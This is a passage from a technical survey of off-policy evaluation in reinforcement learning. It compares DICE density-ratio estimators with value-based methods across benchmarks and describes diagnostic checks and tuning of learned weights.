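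Occupancy corrections are also used in safe online training, where the agent collects new data. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* studies training with thousands of simulators that each run for only a few steps between policy updates. To cover whole episodes, groups of simulators start each batch at different points in the episode. The current policy chooses every action in a batch, so the policy correction is 1 everywhere. But earlier policies led to the states where the batch begins, so the cost estimate is still biased.

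This is the reverse of SemiDICE's problem, since only the state ratio is missing. PIS-DICE trains one network for this ratio and a second as a critic, then clips the weights and normalises them to average one at each starting point. The average distance of the true ratio from 1 bounds the bias in the estimated cost, and the algorithm tightens the cost limit to allow for this bias. Since the true ratio is unknown, the algorithm uses the learned one, and the guarantee needs an extra term for the learned ratio's error. In the experiments, the complete method performed about as well as ordinary safe training and took much less time.

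## Accuracy measured in experiments

The error bounds for learned weights are too loose to predict how accurate an estimate will be on a given problem. Researchers can measure the error directly in a simulator by running the target policy to find its true value and comparing that value with the estimate. The earliest tests favoured DICE methods, but several later comparisons favoured methods that learn a value function.

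### The first tests: DualDICE and GenDICE

In 2019 Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with COP-TD. COP-TD is an older method that learns state ratios by applying the flow equation to single transitions, and it needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. On the Taxi grid, with γ = 0.995, they solved both methods' equations exactly instead of training networks, and the two methods had similar errors. For this test DualDICE learned one number per state, so it also used the known action probabilities.

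The differences appeared on two tasks that need neural networks, Cartpole, a balancing task with two actions, and Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous actions. The Cartpole data had 200 episodes of 250 steps, and the Reacher data had 1,000 episodes of 40 steps. In the hardest case on Cartpole, the target policy earned a reward of about 0.8 per step, and the policy that collected the data earned about 0.1. On Reacher, the figures were −0.12 and −0.50.

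Over 20 runs, DualDICE's estimates came close to the true value on both Cartpole and Reacher, and were more accurate when the target and behaviour policies were more alike. COP-TD approached the true value only on Cartpole with similar policies, and its training on Reacher was too unstable for it to learn anything. Its results were even worse when the action probabilities had to be estimated from the data. A value function trained by minimising Bellman errors gave estimates below −0.4 in the hardest Reacher case, where the true value was −0.12.

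Nachum and colleagues also compared five convex functions of the form f(x) = |x|^p/p on a 10-by-10 grid, with p from 1.25 to 4. The function with p = 1.5 had the lowest error throughout, often by a wide margin, although the quadratic (p = 2) is the natural choice. All five have the same ideal weights, so the difference must come from training or the limits of the networks. Nachum and colleagues left the question open. One possible reason is that the conjugate for p = 1.5, ⅓|ζ|³, has curvature 2|ζ|, which restrains large weights more strongly than the quadratic's constant curvature of 1. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) still uses p = 1.5 for its DualDICE baseline, including on MetaWorld's simulated robot-arm tasks.

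The 2020 tests of GenDICE covered Taxi, Reacher and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. GenDICE had lower errors than DualDICE on Reacher, and on Taxi its advantage was clearest when the discount factor γ was close to 1. Che and colleagues also describe GenDICE as the more stable method at high discount factors. But when the data came from the policy least like the target, GenDICE gave reasonable estimates only with the larger learning rates.

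### Which parts of the objective matter

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested the many optional parts of their objective one at a time on a grid, Cartpole and Reacher. Each dataset had 400 trajectories of 100 to 250 steps, and γ was 0.99.

The choice of estimate affected accuracy the most. Averaging the recorded rewards with the weights ζ gave the most accurate values across tasks and behaviour policies. Estimates from ν were much less accurate. The doubly robust estimate from the Lagrangian improved on them but usually varied more between runs than the weighted average.

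Yang and colleagues then multiplied the rewards, which originally lay between 0 and 1, by 10 or 100, or added 5 or 10 to them. The estimates from ν no longer converged in the same number of training steps, while those from ζ, converted back to the original scale, stayed about the same. This held for linear functions and for neural networks. Target networks, which are slowly updated copies that stabilise value learning, made the estimates from ν more accurate on Reacher but still sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

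The penalty results matched the theory. Penalising ζ gave better estimates than penalising ν, and penalising ν with the reward in the objective visibly biased the estimates. With a penalty on ζ, including the reward made little difference. Training without penalties or extra constraints was less stable and less accurate.

Removing either the positivity constraint or the constraint that the weights average to one also increased the error. The flow equation already implies an average of one when γ is below 1, but enforces it only weakly. For a constant test function, the flow violation is (1−γ)(1 − E_D[ζ]), so at γ = 0.99, weights that average 1.1 violate the equation by only 0.001. The separate constraint compares the average with one directly, without the factor 1−γ.

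Eliminating ζ and training ν alone reduced the variance on the grid and improved the estimates on Cartpole, but it caused bias on Reacher, where the actions are continuous. BestDICE, the preferred version listed in the section on the shared Lagrangian, keeps ζ as a separate function and estimates the value from the weights.

### Standard benchmarks

Each of these papers chose its own tasks, datasets and baselines. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argued that these differences make it hard for practitioners to choose an estimator, and released software for comparing a broad range of them. Fu and colleagues' DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation) benchmark standardises the datasets and supplies the target policies. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one part uses data from D4RL and the other uses data from RL Unplugged,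 another collection of offline datasets.

*Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes the three metrics DOPE uses to score an estimator. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true values. Rank correlation measures how closely the estimated ranking of the policies matches the true ranking. Regret@1 is the value lost by deploying the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

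Different scores can favor different estimators. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 50 and 90. One estimator gives 30, 70 and 110, and another gives 18, 58 and 56. Dividing the mean absolute error by the range of true values, as *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) does, gives 0.25 for the first estimator and 0.21 for the second. But the first ranks the policies correctly, while the second ranks the middle policy highest, and choosing that policy loses 40 points of true value. An estimator with a large but consistent bias can therefore be better for choosing a policy, though not for checking whether a policy meets a fixed standard.

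Two features of DOPE affect how to interpret comparisons with DICE methods. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that DOPE estimates the behaviour policy's action probabilities from the data, which makes importance sampling and doubly robust estimates less accurate than they would be with the true probabilities. DICE methods don't use these probabilities, so a comparison on DOPE is informative for logs that lack them, though online shops and music services can easily record them. The second feature is that DOPE's target policies are snapshots from a single training run, without added noise. The 2023 paper instead used different training algorithms, settings and amounts of noise to produce more varied mismatches between the target policies and the data.

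Ratio estimators are still common baselines. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* includes Yang and colleagues' method among its five classic baselines. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) includes a density-ratio estimator in its D4RL comparison. That comparison uses ten target policies of varying ability, with five runs for each pair of dataset and policy.

### Comparisons with learned value functions

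Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) argued in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* that the leading ratio estimators relied on complex optimisation tricks and worked mostly on toy problems. Their alternative, SR-DICE, has no critic and uses the successor representation, which standard deep reinforcement learning methods can train. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots.

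The method is easiest to derive for weights that are linear in features, ζ = θᵀφ(s,a). Least squares then gives the effective weights from the section on coverage, which depend on the target policy only through its average features, E_π[φ]. Let ψ(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of φ along the target policy's path from (s,a). This is the successor representation, and it obeys a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward. The average features are (1−γ)E[ψ(s₀,a₀)], so the best weights have

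θ = Σ_D⁻¹ (1−γ) E[ψ(s₀,a₀)], where Σ_D = E_D[φφᵀ].

In the two-state example, with one indicator feature for each state-action pair, ψ(A,move) is (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying this by 1−γ = 0.5 and dividing each entry by that pair's share of the data gives the true weights, (0, 5, 1, 0).

Che and colleagues report that SR-DICE had lower errors than other ratio estimators but still did worse than deep off-policy temporal-difference (TD) learning, a close relative of fitted Q-evaluation. The formula for θ suggests why. Substituting it into the weighted average reward gives

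E_D[ζ·r] = (1−γ) E[ψ(s₀,a₀)]ᵀβ, where β = Σ_D⁻¹E_D[φr].

The coefficients β are a least-squares fit of the reward to the features, so ψᵀβ is an estimated value function. With linear weights, SR-DICE therefore gives the same estimate as a particular value-based method. Errors in learning ψ carry over to the estimate, and features that can represent neither the reward nor the ratio add further error.

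In 2025, Che and colleagues tested AVG-DICE, which averages trajectory ratios, against older estimators on classic control problems and simulated robots. They used 4,000 transitions per task, in trajectories of 100 steps, with γ = 0.95 and ten runs. The behaviour policies were close to the target policies, with either 30% random actions mixed in or twice the action variance. BestDICE and COP-TD generally had larger mean squared errors than off-policy TD, and only SR-DICE was comparable to it. AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks and was competitive on Hopper and CartPole.

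This result depends on tuning. Che and colleagues tuned AVG-DICE for this dataset size, trajectory length and discount factor, but ran the other ratio estimators with their published settings. When they changed the discount factor on Walker, a two-legged robot, AVG-DICE did worse than both TD and SR-DICE.

AVG-DICE's low errors on robots must come largely from its regression, which pools similar states, and from the regression's penalties. Its unbiasedness can't explain them, because a plain average of the regression targets would be extremely noisy. Doubling the variance of a Gaussian policy gives the one-step ratio a second moment of 2/√3, or about 1.15, for each action dimension, which comes to 2.37 for Walker's six dimensions. Even after multiplying by γ², the second moment of the targets more than doubles at every step.

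Van der Laan and Kallus removed several of these complications in their tests of FORE, the method that repeatedly applies the flow equation to the weights. One test problem has a two-dimensional continuous state-action space with Gaussian noise. The ratio estimators all used a three-parameter class that contains the true ratio, and the value estimators used another that contains the true value function, so neither approach suffered from a badly chosen model. The critics were also tuned favourably. The table gives the root mean squared error in the policy value with 10,000 transitions, over 300 repetitions.

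| Estimator | Main function learned | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | Value function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation with FORE weights | Value function, using the estimated ratio as regression weights | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | Ratio | 0.319 |
| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 |
| Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation | Value function | 41,800 |

The two best methods and the worst all learn a value function. Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation diverged because each round multiplied its errors by about 1.22. Weighting the regression by the estimated ratio reduced this factor to 0.68. So in this problem the weights were far more useful for stabilising a value function than for averaging rewards.

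FORE had the smallest error in the weights at every sample size, but minimax weight learning had the smallest value error of the three ratio estimators. As expected from the theory, the estimator with the most accurate weights did not give the most accurate value. In a separate test with 5,000 transitions, the value errors of the ratio estimators grew roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while those of minimax Q-function learning and weighted fitted Q-evaluation were less sensitive to the discount factor γ.

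A seven-state problem shows the instability of fitted Q-evaluation more clearly. One state makes up 5% of the data but 79% of the target policy's discounted time. Fitted Q-evaluation multiplies the error by 2.1 each round, even though its one-parameter function class contains the true value function. With FORE weights, the error is multiplied by 0.8 instead. Van der Laan and Kallus also ran controlled experiments on occupancy weighting alone, which illustrate the trade-off between convergence speed and coverage.

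### Separating the explanations

Saddle-point instability is the usual explanation for poor results with DICE, and there is good evidence that it matters. Nachum and colleagues found DualDICE and COP-TD equally accurate on Taxi, where they solved the equations exactly. The two methods differed in accuracy only when neural networks were trained. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the two constraints and a penalty on ζ each reduced the error. None of the three changes the ideal weights, so the benefit must come from easier training or from limiting the errors caused by finite data and a restricted function class.

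But instability cannot explain the whole accuracy gap between ratio estimation and value-based methods. FORE has no saddle point, yet its error in the Gaussian problem was 17 times that of minimax Q-function learning, which has one. Network design cannot fully explain the gap either, because the ratio and value classes in that experiment had only three parameters each. The effect of network design on large tasks is harder to judge, because published comparisons usually change the method and its features together.

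Reward scale explains failures of estimates based on ν but explains little about estimates from the weights, which barely changed when Yang and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100. Shifting the rewards can still reveal a badly normalised ζ, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c·E_D[ζ] to the estimate. If the weights average 0.95 and c is 10, the shift adds 9.5 instead of 10, which alone makes the estimate 0.5 too low.

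Poor coverage makes estimates worse, as seen in every test with several behaviour policies. It less convincingly explains why ratio estimators do worse than value functions, because Che and colleagues' behaviour policies were close to the targets and the Gaussian data covered the whole space.

A simpler explanation fits the Gaussian results. A weighted average multiplies every error in the weights by the full reward and adds sampling noise from the weighted rewards, w·r. An estimate from a value function averages over starting states, where the function may vary little, and can exploit a simple relation between rewards and states. This advantage disappears if the value function is hard to represent or its training diverges. Van der Laan and Kallus used function classes that contain both the true ratio and the true value function, so their results don't show which is easier to represent in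 a real application.

### Checking weights without the true value

Outside a simulator nobody knows the true value, so an analyst has to check whether the weights have the properties that correct weights must have. The most informative of these is satisfying the flow equation. To test this, the analyst sets aside some transitions and starting states before training, chooses test functions g, and compares the held-out average of ζ(s,a)(g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′)) with (1−γ) times the average of g(s₀,a₀). Useful test functions include indicators of particular regions, the input features, and a value function from fitted Q-evaluation. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* measures flow violations in a similar way to distinguish occupancy ratios from policy corrections.

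Two cheaper checks are the average weight, which should be close to one, and the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σζ)² / Σζ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same sampling noise. The table applies all three checks to the two-state example, where the true value is 0.5. The flow column gives the largest violation for any g between −1 and 1.

| Weights | Average | n_eff/n | Largest flow violation | Estimated value |
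|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio (0, 5, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All equal to one | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Policy corrections (0, 4, 1.2, 0) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| True ratio capped at 2 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The average weight shows only the capping. It is the flow test for a constant function, so it doesn't show where the weights are too high or too low. It also becomes meaningless if training forces the average to one or the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

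The effective sample size is lowest for the correct weights and highest for weights that do not depend on the target policy. It measures sampling noise, not bias, so a high value is not evidence that the weights are correct. A very low value indicates that a few records determine the estimate.

Of the three tests, only the flow test detects every wrong set of weights here, but a larger violation does not always mean a larger value error. The capped weights have a larger violation than the policy corrections but happen to give the correct value. For weights that average to one, the value error is at most the largest violation times half the range of Q. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that range can be 100, so a violation of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.5.

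Noise can also hide a violation. For the policy corrections, the indicator of (A,move) should reveal a violation of 0.1, but with 100 held-out records the standard error is 0.12. Reducing it to 0.05, half the violation, takes nearly 600 records. Large weights add more noise, so the test is least able to detect a violation where the weights are most likely to be wrong.

Poorly chosen test functions can also miss gaps in the data. Suppose the two-state data contained no record of (B,stay). Weights that describe a policy of always moving would then average to one and pass every test function that depends only on the state, but they would give a value of one third instead of one half. An indicator of (B,stay) would reveal the gap, because the target policy visits that pair and no record can account for those visits. The average weight in the coverage-stopped version of FORE is a more direct check,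 since it estimates how much of the target policy's occupancy lies within the data.

Negative weights are another certain sign of error, because a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* reports some in its DualDICE runs. A network that can output only positive numbers never produces negative weights, even if its weights are equally inaccurate. No check of this kind can detect hidden causes that influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes, because the same causes affected the held-out transitions.

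### Choosing the settings

Choosing learning rates, penalties and network sizes requires a similar substitute for the true value. Che and colleagues chose the AVG-DICE settings that gave the lowest actual error in the estimated value, but an analyst with only a dataset cannot compute that error. Errors published after such tuning show what a well-tuned method can achieve, and errors in real applications are likely to be larger.

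The training objective of a saddle-point method is a poor guide for tuning, because improving ν lowers it and improving ζ raises it, so two good functions can give the same value as two bad ones. The largest flow violation on held-out data is a better guide if the test functions stay the same for all settings. Methods without a critic are easier to tune one step at a time. Each round of FORE, for example, minimises an ordinary loss that can also be computed on held-out records, although a low loss in one round does not rule out errors carried over from earlier rounds.

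If an older policy has a known value, the analyst can remove its records from the dataset, estimate its value from the rest, and choose the settings that give the closest estimate. This tests the entire procedure, including the final average. But the test is less informative the more the old policy differs from the new one, and settings that work for small ratios may fail when the new policy requires large ones.
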